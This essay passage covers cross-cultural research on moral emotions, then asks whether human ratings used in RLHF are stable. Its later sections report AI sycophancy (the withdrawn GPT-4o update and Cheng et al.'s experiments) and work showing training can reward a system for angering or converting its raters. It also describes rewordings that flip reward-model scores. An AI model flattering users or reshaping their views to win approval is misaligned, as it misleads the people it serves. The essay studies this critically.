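The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett wrote that the Utku have no concept of anger. *Ukta concept for anger*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, adds that they do have a word for anger, but that scholars disagree about whether it means much the same as the English word or something more like "childish, dangerous behavior". Dixon lists five Utku words connected with hostility, including one for scolding, one for physical attack and one that also means being clogged up with foreign matter. He thinks none is equivalent to "anger" and that they mainly describe what people do.

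Westermarck did not need an exact equivalent, because his definition of resentment is broad and some of the five words can refer to feeling hostile. Dixon's other observation, that none of the definitions includes wanting to retaliate, is more of a problem for him, because he thought people would never have had ideas of right and wrong without a desire to make offenders suffer in return.

A list of definitions is weak evidence about this, since an English dictionary can define "anger" without mentioning revenge. The treatment of Briggs is more informative but ambiguous. The whole camp turned against her for something she had done to one man and his guests, which looks like shared resentment. But they may only have been avoiding someone they thought dangerous, as people avoid a bad-tempered dog.

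### What emotion words can show

The people of Ifaluk, a small Pacific atoll, have a more exact word for moral anger than English does. In *Unnatural Emotions* (1988), the anthropologist Catherine Lutz reports that they use *song* for the anger a person is entitled to feel when someone breaks a rule, for instance by not sharing food. They have separate words for the irritability of a sick person and for annoyance with one's relatives. *Song* is close to what Westermarck meant by moral disapproval.

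*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,474 languages from 20 families. The researchers looked for single words that cover two ideas, which often occur when speakers think of the ideas as similar. Persian, for example, has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. For each family, the researchers grouped 24 emotion concepts by which ones tended to share a word. They then scored how closely the groupings matched between families, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

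The average agreement between language families was only 0.09 for clusters of emotion words, compared with 0.35 for colour words. When the researchers kept only the pairs of clusters too alike to be a coincidence, the scores rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Anger clustered with envy in one family of languages from the Caucasus, and with hatred, badness and pride in the Austronesian languages, spoken from Madagascar to Polynesia. Families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar clusters, probably because their speakers had shared ancestors or borrowed from one another.

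This is good evidence that a word translated as "anger" can have different associations in different places, but it is not evidence that any people lacks anger, because the comparison starts from words linguists have already matched to English concepts. Westermarck also warned that language is "a rough generalizer". He thought people who use one word for a bad man and bad food can still tell the two kinds of badness apart.

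Jackson and colleagues did find that in nearly all the language families, the clusters mainly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and calm emotions from agitated ones. Whether an emotion makes people approach or avoid something, and how social it is, mattered much less. A retributive emotion involves pleasure or pain, but it is also directed at whoever caused that pleasure or pain. The features that emotion words share around the world therefore only partly support Westermarck's view.

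### Contempt, anger and disgust

Even if every people has anger, some may condemn certain acts out of a different emotion. Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999), in *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, proposed that three emotions correspond to three moral codes described by the anthropologist Richard Shweder:

| Code | Example of a violation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Community, including respect for rank | a cleaner sits in the company president's chair | contempt |
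| Autonomy, or individual rights | someone steals a purse | anger |
| Divinity, or purity and sanctity | someone desecrates a holy object | disgust |

"The CAD Triad Hypothesis" (Rozin et al., 1999) proposes that people feel contempt at violations of communal duties and hierarchy, anger at violations of individual rights, and disgust at violations of purity. American and Japanese students read descriptions of such acts and chose the face or the word that best fitted each one. Their choices mostly matched the proposal in both countries. If the proposal is right, Westermarck's account of disapproval as a kind of resentment is too narrow, because people who feel contempt look down on someone without necessarily wanting to hurt him, and people who feel disgust want to get away.

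Later work has made the match look less neat. Royzman's group found in *CAD or MAD?* (2014) that religious violations that carry no risk of disease mainly make people angry. In another comparison, Americans, Indians and Japanese all chose angry faces more often than contemptuous ones for violations of both rights and community rules. When rating emotion words instead, the Japanese reported more contempt than anger for both. The apparent cultural difference may therefore have more to do with the Japanese words than with what Japanese people feel.

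The word "disgust" is ambiguous in English too. *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* found that people rated violations of rights as more disgusting than violations of purity. *Disgust*, a chapter in a university textbook, describes North Americans as morally disgusted by racism and betrayal, Japanese people by failures to follow group norms, and Hindus by violations of caste and purity. Some people who call racism disgusting may simply be angry about it. Anger seems to play a part in condemning all three kinds of violation, as Westermarck would expect, but contempt and disgust may well contribute something that anger does not.

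### Shame and guilt

Westermarck thought that people judge themselves with the same emotions they use to judge others, so a guilty person disapproves of himself much as he would disapprove of someone else. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict popularized the distinction between cultures that rely on guilt and cultures that rely on shame. In *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), she put the United States in the first group and Japan in the second. Shame fits Westermarck's scheme less well, because an ashamed person typically wants to hide rather than punish himself.

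How ashamed people feel seems to depend on how badly others would think of them. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2018) asked 899 people in 15 small communities about discreditable acts and traits. Some rated how ashamed they would be, and others rated how badly they would think of someone else in that position. The two sets of ratings matched closely within each community, and often between distant communities. People can also be ashamed of poverty or a stammer, which nobody resents them for, so they can feel shame without believing they have done wrong.

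The Inuit emotion that Briggs calls *ilira-* combines shame, fear of being scolded, fear of refusing people or being refused, intense respect, and awe of someone whose actions one cannot control. English speakers treat these as separate feelings. *Ilira-* is unpleasant, but Inuit told Briggs that nobody could learn to behave without it. She thinks it made people watch for the slightest sign of displeasure in others and quietly put things right. Similarly, on Ifaluk, someone who has aroused *song* is supposed to feel *metagu*, a kind of fear.

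These examples suggest that a community can keep order without much guilt. Strawson and Gibbard would have to explain such communities, because both linked guilt closely to anger at others. Westermarck can account for them more easily. The Inuit and the people of Ifaluk fear displeasure, and they would have little reason to if nobody were ever displeased with an offender.

### Gratitude without thanks

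Much less is known about gratitude. *Cross-Cultural Nomological Network of Gratitude* notes that most research on gratitude and psychological health comes from Western countries. It also cites a comparison in which American men felt grateful less often than German men and sometimes preferred to hide their gratitude.

*Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) reports how often people say thanks. The researchers filmed everyday life in homes and villages among speakers of eight languages from five continents, and picked out moments when one person asked another for something, such as passing the salt. The other person complied in 928 cases. The researchers counted any sign of appreciation as thanks, including a nod or the word "sweet", but found it in only 51 of these cases, or 5.5%.

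English speakers filmed in Britain gave thanks most often, after 18 of 124 requests, and Italians did so about as often. Speakers of Cha'palaa, in Ecuador, gave no thanks in any of 96 cases. Their language has no set phrase for "thank you", and some speakers know the Spanish word "gracias" but cannot translate it. Speakers of Lao, or of Siwu in Ghana, may find it bizarre to be thanked for doing what someone asked.

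None of this shows that Cha'palaa speakers are ungrateful. Floyd and colleagues think that people who live together rely on a shared understanding of what they owe each other. Someone who passes the salt is only doing his part, like the father in Westermarck's example who supports his children. A better test would be to film people after someone has done them an unusual kindness that required some sacrifice.

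Even people who have words for thanks often express gratitude in other ways. *Exploring domains and ways of expressing gratitude in older couples* reports that everyone interviewed was grateful to their partner for something, but only a third mentioned saying thank you. Others showed affection or did small favours. According to *Why do we feel close to a person who expresses gratitude?*, Japanese people can show gratitude by apologising, although in that study speakers who apologised seemed less warm than those who said thank you.

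One Inuit expression for liking a person also means considering that person good, which is a small piece of evidence for Westermarck's link between friendly feeling and the word "good". Briggs describes a mother asking her three-year-old daughter, as a game, whether she considered Briggs good. When the girl said no, her mother asked who gave her tea, and who gave her bannock and jam. The mother was treating the benefits someone gives as a reason to call that person good. But she may have meant only that the girl ought to like Briggs, and a child's liking for whoever feeds her is very different from disinterested approval.

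### The case for giving up anger

The Utku thought anger childish, and many philosophers have agreed. The Roman Stoic Seneca, in *On Anger*, distinguished anger from the jolt people feel when someone insults them. People can't help the jolt, but it becomes anger only if they accept that they have been wronged and ought to have revenge, and they can refuse to. Aristotle's followers replied that a good man would be angry if someone killed his father. Seneca answered that a good man would defend or avenge his father because it was his duty, and would do it better with a clear head.

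The *Dhammapada*, an early collection of Buddhist verses, advises people to overcome anger with love. Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argued for this by comparing people who injure us to bile. Bile causes a sick man great pain, but he isn't angry with it, because it has no choice. People who injure him are also driven by causes, including their own anger, so he has no better reason to be angry with them. Strawson would say that ordinary people cannot see everyone this way all the time. Buddhists can agree, since they think doing so takes years of training.

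The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish is misguided. If a man murders a woman's friend, his suffering will not bring the friend back. It could restore the woman's standing if she was angry because he had humiliated her, but Nussbaum thinks people should not care so much about their standing. She recommends turning quickly to what would do some good, such as preventing other murders. She accepts one kind of anger, which she calls Transition-Anger, in which a person thinks that an act is outrageous and that something must be done about it, but does not want anyone to suffer in return.

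Owen Flanagan, another American philosopher, draws on Buddhism and anthropology to argue that people have more choice about anger than they think. In *How to Do Things with Emotions* (2021), he objects mainly to anger that seeks revenge or passes one's pain on to others, and recommends a mature sense of shame instead. He has also described asking the Dalai Lama whether it would have been right to kill Hitler to stop him. The Dalai Lama replied that it would, but that one should not do it in anger.

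### Westermarck's reply

Westermarck knew of many teachings against anger, from the Talmud, the Koran, Greece, India and China. He argued that they condemn personal hatred and revenge but not impartial indignation and punishment. The Hindu Laws of Manu tell a man to bless anyone who curses him, but they also warn that a king who pardons a thief takes on the thief's guilt. Thomas Aquinas thought that good people patiently bear injuries to themselves, but not injuries to God and their neighbours.

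This is a convincing account of Manu and Aquinas, and it supports Westermarck's view that moral disapproval is a disinterested form of resentment. But Westermarck's reply works only if these teachings allow anger on behalf of others, and Seneca and Shantideva both rejected such anger. Seneca's good man is not angry even on behalf of his murdered father. Shantideva told his readers not to be angry with people who injure their teachers and relatives, or who destroy sacred images.

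Westermarck suspected that people who claim to feel only sorrow at a wrong act "do not understand their own minds", and he refused to believe that anyone could merely be sorry for the person who had committed an atrocity. Seneca gives some support to this view. He advised people to rise above injuries, but also remarked that the most contemptuous revenge is to think an enemy not worth taking revenge on. Still, if Westermarck dismisses everyone who reports having no resentment, no report could be evidence against his view.

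The claim that moral concepts originate in emotional reactions can be defended without this answer. Shantideva learned the word for "wrong" from people who got angry, and he could have kept using it after he stopped getting angry himself. Westermarck found it fascinating that the most humane morality condemns satisfying the very desire it came from. The claim that moral concepts get their meaning from these reactions is easier to challenge. If a judge who has trained himself out of all resentment sentences a poisoner, and fully means it when he calls the poisoning wrong, then the meaning of "wrong" does not depend on the speaker's tendency to feel resentment.

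Whether the judge is a counterexample depends on what he still wants. Westermarck held that when people have time to think, their resentment aims less at the offender's pain than at changing his will, so sincere repentance ends it. But repentance is painful, so someone who wants the poisoner to understand what he did and be sorry for it wants him to feel something painful, even if only for the good it will do. Nussbaum's Transition-Anger could include this desire, which would make it close to resentment in Westermarck's sense. A judge who wanted only to keep the poisoner away from other people's food would be a counterexample, if he still thought the man had done wrong and was not merely dangerous.

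## Whether people's reactions are steady enough to train an AI system on

Developers already train AI systems on people's reactions. One of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system to produce the kinds of reply that people rate highly. A developer can use RLHF without believing that emotions determine what is right. But if ratings depend on the rater's mood, the wording of the question or who happened to answer, training may reward something other than what people value.

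### From a rating to a trained system

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that her brother borrowed money from her and hasn't repaid it. Reply A condemns the brother. Reply B suggests reasons why he might be short of money. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps by which people's choices between such replies change the system:

1. Developers train a language model, a program that produces text, until it can answer questions.
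2. People compare pairs of replies, such as A and B. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any reply a numerical score.
3. The language model produces many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The reward model is necessary because people could not rate all the replies that the third step produces. It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

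P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability that people choose A is 0.5, and if A scores 1 higher, it is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For a single pair where people choose A with probability p, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)).

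The formula gives each reply one score and treats any remaining variation in people's choices as chance. This describes their choices poorly if people disagree with one another or if the same person's reactions change. Even when people's reactions are steady, the scores can be wrong because of how researchers ask the question or how the reward model works.

### Ratings that come close to moral emotions

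Most ratings aren't expressions of moral emotion. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation. One reply tells him to practise and stop overthinking, and the other begins by acknowledging how stressful it sounds. Someone who prefers the warmer reply doesn't necessarily think the blunt one is morally wrong. Developers also train systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no human reaction.

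Ratings of harm come closer. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate 150 requests that someone might send to an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (for example, asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (for example, asking how to traffic children across borders). But people can judge a request dangerous without feeling hostile towards whoever sent it. Harm also differs from ill will, as Strawson's example of the trodden hand shows.

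Verdicts on everyday conduct are closer still. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took some of the verdicts in their ETHICS dataset from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters have no stake in the quarrel, so any anger they feel is disinterested in Westermarck's sense. But a voter may also apply a familiar rule and feel nothing, like the clerk with the false receipt. Neither dataset records what people felt as they answered, so the two can provide direct evidence of how steady moral ratings are, but not of how steady the emotions are.

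### When raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters are strict about debts and choose the reply condemning the brother with probability 0.9. The other 40% are lenient and choose it with probability 0.2. Across all raters, the probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the scores differ by about 0.49.

That gap of 0.62 represents a mild preference for condemning the brother, which nobody in the example has. The strict raters alone would produce a gap of 2.20, and the lenient raters alone a gap of −1.39. Training on the pooled score pushes the system towards condemnation for everyone, including lenient users. Collecting more ratings from the same mixture of people would only make the estimate of 0.62 more precise.

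Li and colleagues found that people disagreed more about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range of harm. One request was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in incidents of self-harm. A researcher, a worried parent or someone in danger could ask for that, and raters may have disagreed because they imagined different people asking.

The content of a request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' own traits, such as education, politics and experience of abuse online, explained only about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues also considered combinations of traits. They point out that their design limits these figures, because the requests varied far more than the raters did. Still, a developer who sorted people by education or politics would probably miss much of the disagreement. Safety models predicted raters' judgements better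 when adjusted to each individual, though there was still plenty of room for improvement.

### When one person changes

Suppose a single rater chooses the reply condemning the brother with probability 0.8 when she is angry and 0.4 when she is calm. If she makes half her ratings in anger, the average is 0.6 and the gap is 0.41. If she makes a quarter of them in anger, the average is 0.5 and the gap is zero. If she is always calm, the gap is −0.41. The reward model may therefore score either reply higher, or score them equally, depending on how often she was angry while rating.

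Whether this is a mistake depends on why she is angry. If she is angry about the brother's conduct, her anger may be the reaction the developer wants to learn from. If she is angry because she just received a parking ticket, her anger is incidental and should not count. The experiments with unrelated disgust and anger suggest that the example exaggerates the problem of incidental emotion.

People do change their answers, whether or not mood is the reason. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observed in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that researchers usually survey each person only once, so they cannot tell a lasting moral view from a passing mood or whim. Their own studies repeated the same questions but were small. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive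 a kidney.

The patients' descriptions included how many years of life each would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed. The last two could arouse something like resentment, although the researchers did not measure it. The main analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and the researchers changed the order of the details and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats.

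On average, people gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. These reactions are fairly steady for such difficult questions, but the changes still affected training. A Bradley–Terry model trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady both in their answers and in how they weighed the patients' characteristics than for people who were steady in both.

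Deciding which changes a developer should ignore is harder. Many participants came to rely on fewer characteristics over the sessions. They may have grown tired and stopped reading carefully, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Their participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over no more than two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about changes over years or among doctors.

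### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers have spent years improving how they combine people's ratings without checking whether those ratings express preferences at all. Surveys have long had this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, as if they had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

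Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models and scored the replies.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | An ordinary greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
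| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness about the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't measure how common each kind is among ratings in general.

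The classification also depends on judgement. The researchers called a response a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about it. But PRISM often showed people several replies side by side, so someone might have scored a plain greeting low because a friendlier one was next to it. The rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues report about 20% for very similar pairs in their main results, but about 55% in a later check with the same similarity cut-off.

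Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to test whether wording affects people's reactions, picking out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. People rated the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

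Such swings sometimes cancel out in the average. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average rating differed by only one point. In the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65. For a developer who uses only averages, the wording would therefore matter little in the software pair but would change the answer in the reactor pair. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since maximising power sounds more like a normal aim than ignoring alarms. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others might have decided differently.

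### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across a random selection of requests. They treated people whose ratings varied more within themes as less consistent.

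They simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if it scored above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone has a smaller effect than the claim suggests.

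Li's team had also chosen mostly borderline requests, on which a small change can reverse a verdict. Removing half the raters at random would probably reverse some verdicts too, and comparing the two results would show how much the raters' inconsistency mattered.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem because it counts varied ratings within a theme as inconsistent, even though PluriHarms deliberately includes requests of very different severity. Someone who rates a question about avoiding self-harm at 20 and a request for methods at 90 has good reason to vary, but looks less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90. This could partly explain why the raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as more consistent gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as a sign that unstable ratings are biased towards permissiveness,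 but it may also mean that some permissive raters paid more attention to the details.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people are simply careless, to which they reply that inconsistencies also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and topic. Another is that a more elaborate statistical model could allow for unreliable raters. They reply that different failures need different treatment, since a rating with no preference behind it contains nothing to recover, while one that depends on wording may reveal something if the researcher asks more carefully. This second reply is persuasive whatever the right percentage is. But they accept that nobody yet knows whether removing or discounting inconsistent ratings would produce better reward models.

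### Reward models that change with the wording

A reward model might be unstable even if every rater were perfectly steady. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that rewording replies without changing their main content reversed the preferences of four reward models. The researchers began with pairs in which the better reply had the higher score. They found the words that most affected each score, had another language model replace them with similar words, and repeated this until the order reversed.

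In one example, a user says he feels better when he drinks a lot. The better reply suggests breathing exercises, and the worse one says it's good that he enjoys drinking. Rewording the replies left their advice much the same, but the worse one then scored higher. The researchers could also reverse some scores by adding a warning to a good reply and a claim of safety to a bad one.

These results show that a high score can depend on words that make no difference to the advice. Because the researchers kept rewording until they succeeded, the results do not show how often an ordinary paraphrase would change a score. The researchers also assume that people would keep their original preference after the rewording. But the reactor example suggests that people sometimes react to wording too, so a reward model could have picked up some of this sensitivity from its raters.

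The researchers tried to repair the reward models by adding a correction to their scores. On replies to potentially harmful requests, this restored the right order in 81% to 100% of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 21% to 65% of the paraphrased pairs. It also reversed the order of 2% to 15% of the original pairs, which the reward models had scored correctly.

### Predicting what a country thinks

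Moral opinion differs between countries, so a developer might want a system to predict local opinion instead of applying one average everywhere. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested how well about 20 language models do this. They compared the models' judgements of topics such as divorce, abortion and tax evasion in particular countries with the results of two international opinion surveys.

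The results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries, and 0.62 with a Pew survey of 39 countries. Meta's earlier Llama 2 had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60 with the same surveys, so it tended to give higher acceptability ratings to things the public rated as less acceptable. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

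Even GPT-4o's results are weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than they seem. People in most countries find divorce easier to justify than theft. A model that reproduced this pattern but gave every country identical scores would still agree fairly well with the surveys, because the correlations combine differences between topics with differences between countries. A better test would check whether the model correctly ranked countries by their tolerance of each topic.

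The models' average errors were largest for political violence, suicide and stealing. People nearly everywhere condemn some of these acts, so a model that gave middling scores would be far off on them. The survey figures are also flawed, because Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers in the World Values Survey as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes a country look stricter if many of its people did not answer.

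A national average also hides disagreement within the country. In the example of the brother's debt, a system could correctly predict the national average of 0.62 without describing the reactions of either the strict or the lenient people.

### Which remedies suit which problem

If groups of people really disagree, a developer can keep their reactions separate by fitting a reward model to each group or person, or by predicting the whole spread of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues support such methods for genuine preferences. These methods work best when each user can get a different reply. They don't settle whether a system should help someone do something that may injure a third person, because any answer affects people who disagree about it, so somebody has to decide whose reactions count. Adam Smith would have consulted an impartial spectator, but an average of raters is not impartial if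 most of them have the same stake in the answer.

To detect changes in a person's answers, the developer needs to ask the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Because repeating a question doesn't explain why an answer changed, Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense if a person has thought the matter over, but it makes things worse if she is tired.

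Spreading the work over several days would reduce the effect of raters' moods, if those moods vary from day to day. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not help. The rater who was angry half the time would still produce a gap of 0.41 after another thousand ratings.

If the question is the problem, the developer should change it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract words such as "harmful" with concrete examples, and adding an "unsure" option for people who have no view. Testing equivalent wordings can reveal problems in both the ratings and the reward model. Fitting a personal reward model would be a mistake here, because it would treat a person's confusion about the scale as part of their values.

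None of these checks can show that a steady reaction is a good one. The householders who see nothing wrong with cheating their servants might give the same answer every day, however the question is worded and whatever their mood. Their ratings would pass every consistency test, and a reward model could learn them accurately.

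## What a system learns when it is rewarded for approval

Even a steady reaction is a poor target if the system can change it. The rater in the earlier example picks the reply condemning her brother with probability 0.8 when she is angry and 0.4 when she is calm. If she stays calm, the system does best by offering the milder reply, which she picks with probability 0.6. But if it first reminds her of things her brother has borrowed, and she gets angry, it can condemn him and win her approval with probability 0.8. Training that rewards approval would favour making her angry, even if nobody intended that.

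A system can also raise its score without changing how she feels about her brother, by telling her that she was generous to lend the money and has been remarkably patient. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to praise users and agree with them too readily.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

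The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. That is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and gave no figures separating this reward's effect from that of the other changes.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users and released it. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it also measured approval. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

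### Advice about personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 language models flatter people and how the flattery affects those people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

To measure flattery, the researchers used 2,000 forum posts about personal quarrels in which the forum's voters had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Random answers would have done so about as often, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the writers or judging badly. The stronger evidence comes from ordinary requests for advice, where the models endorsed what people had done or planned 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers tested the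 models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may flatter less.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a quarrel of their own, for instance about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had told the model to treat the person's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the others. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

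The other two experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in quarrels from the forum and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points for being in the right and 1.5 and 1.0 for making amends. Whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written the reply made no reliable difference to these judgements. After a critical reply, 75% of participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

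None of the experiments had a neutral version, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who doubted themselves after the model condemned them. The experiments give good evidence that a model's stance changes how people judge their own conduct, but they don't show how much of that change comes from flattery.

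Participants' opinions of the replies have the same problem. They rated the flattering ones 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use that model again, but the only alternative was a model that told them they had behaved badly. Many might have preferred a fair-minded reply to either.

Participants might not have recognised flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that they considered the flattering and critical versions equally objective. One reason may be that the flattering replies expressed approval in neutral, academic language and seldom said outright that the user was right. Developers therefore can't rely on users to mark down flattery.

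### Whether such feedback rewards partiality

A woman who rates advice about her own quarrel is not disinterested, so her rating, however sincere, cannot express moral approval in Westermarck's sense. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A system that learned from such ratings would learn to leave out much of what an impartial judge needs to know.

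There is less evidence about resentment. The participants were mostly defending their own conduct, and the researchers measured how right they felt, not how angry they were. Flattery seems to have reduced their guilt more than it increased their anger at anyone else. OpenAI's admission that its update fuelled anger is more relevant, but the company gave no figures. In a direct test, people would describe wrongs that others had done to them, then rate one reply that shared their anger and another that explained the other person's side. They would probably rate the angry reply higher, at least while the wrong was recent.

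In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Meng objected that people are likely to be sycophantic too, and that a less agreeable system might seem less empathetic. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they had compared the models with people who had no personal stake in the quarrel. They accepted that closer acquaintances might have answered differently, and that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the system to play.

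This exchange is fair, just as it is fair for a friend to take someone's side after a bad day. The danger is that the user mistakes the system's bias in her favor for an outsider's judgment.

### When the system can change the person who rates it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. It uses θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how the person rates a system's actions, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's θ. The usual theory assumes one fixed reward function.

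Suppose the person rates each action as they feel at that moment. Leaving aside changes in the outside world, the system then does best by maximising

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ_H−1(a_H−1)

Here a₀ is the system's first action, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at that point, and H is the number of steps the system takes into account.

Their example is a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 to begin with. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further dose at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, exposing him at every step scores

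−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2. A system that looks at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can earn a higher average rating after the change than it could without the change, then changing the person is the best strategy for any system that plans far enough ahead. Whatever the system loses by bringing about the change does not matter in the long run, because the loss happens only once.

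Scoring one reply at a time, as developers often do in RLHF, can still reward a system for influencing the rater, because the rater scores a reply after it has had its effect. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting the person as they are at the end judge everything that came before. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so a system can be rewarded for converting him in a single step. Flattery can work in the same way, since the reply has already pleased the person who rates it.

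A developer could instead reward the system based only on the person's original reactions. The system would then gain nothing by changing Bob's reactions later. But if Bob was a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. It could also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though he hated it.

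Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find faults in all of them. One of the most cautious lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would rate the action at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Bob's two versions disagree so completely that a system with this objective could only leave him alone.

The mathematics cannot determine which Bob should decide. Someone who hates his first piano lessons and later loves playing could have the same numbers as Bob, and most people would be glad that his teacher persisted. Telling the two cases apart requires judging whether the influence was legitimate, which the ratings do not record. The model also describes a system that maximises its score perfectly, so it shows what training rewards but not how far any existing system has gone.

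### Emotional wording

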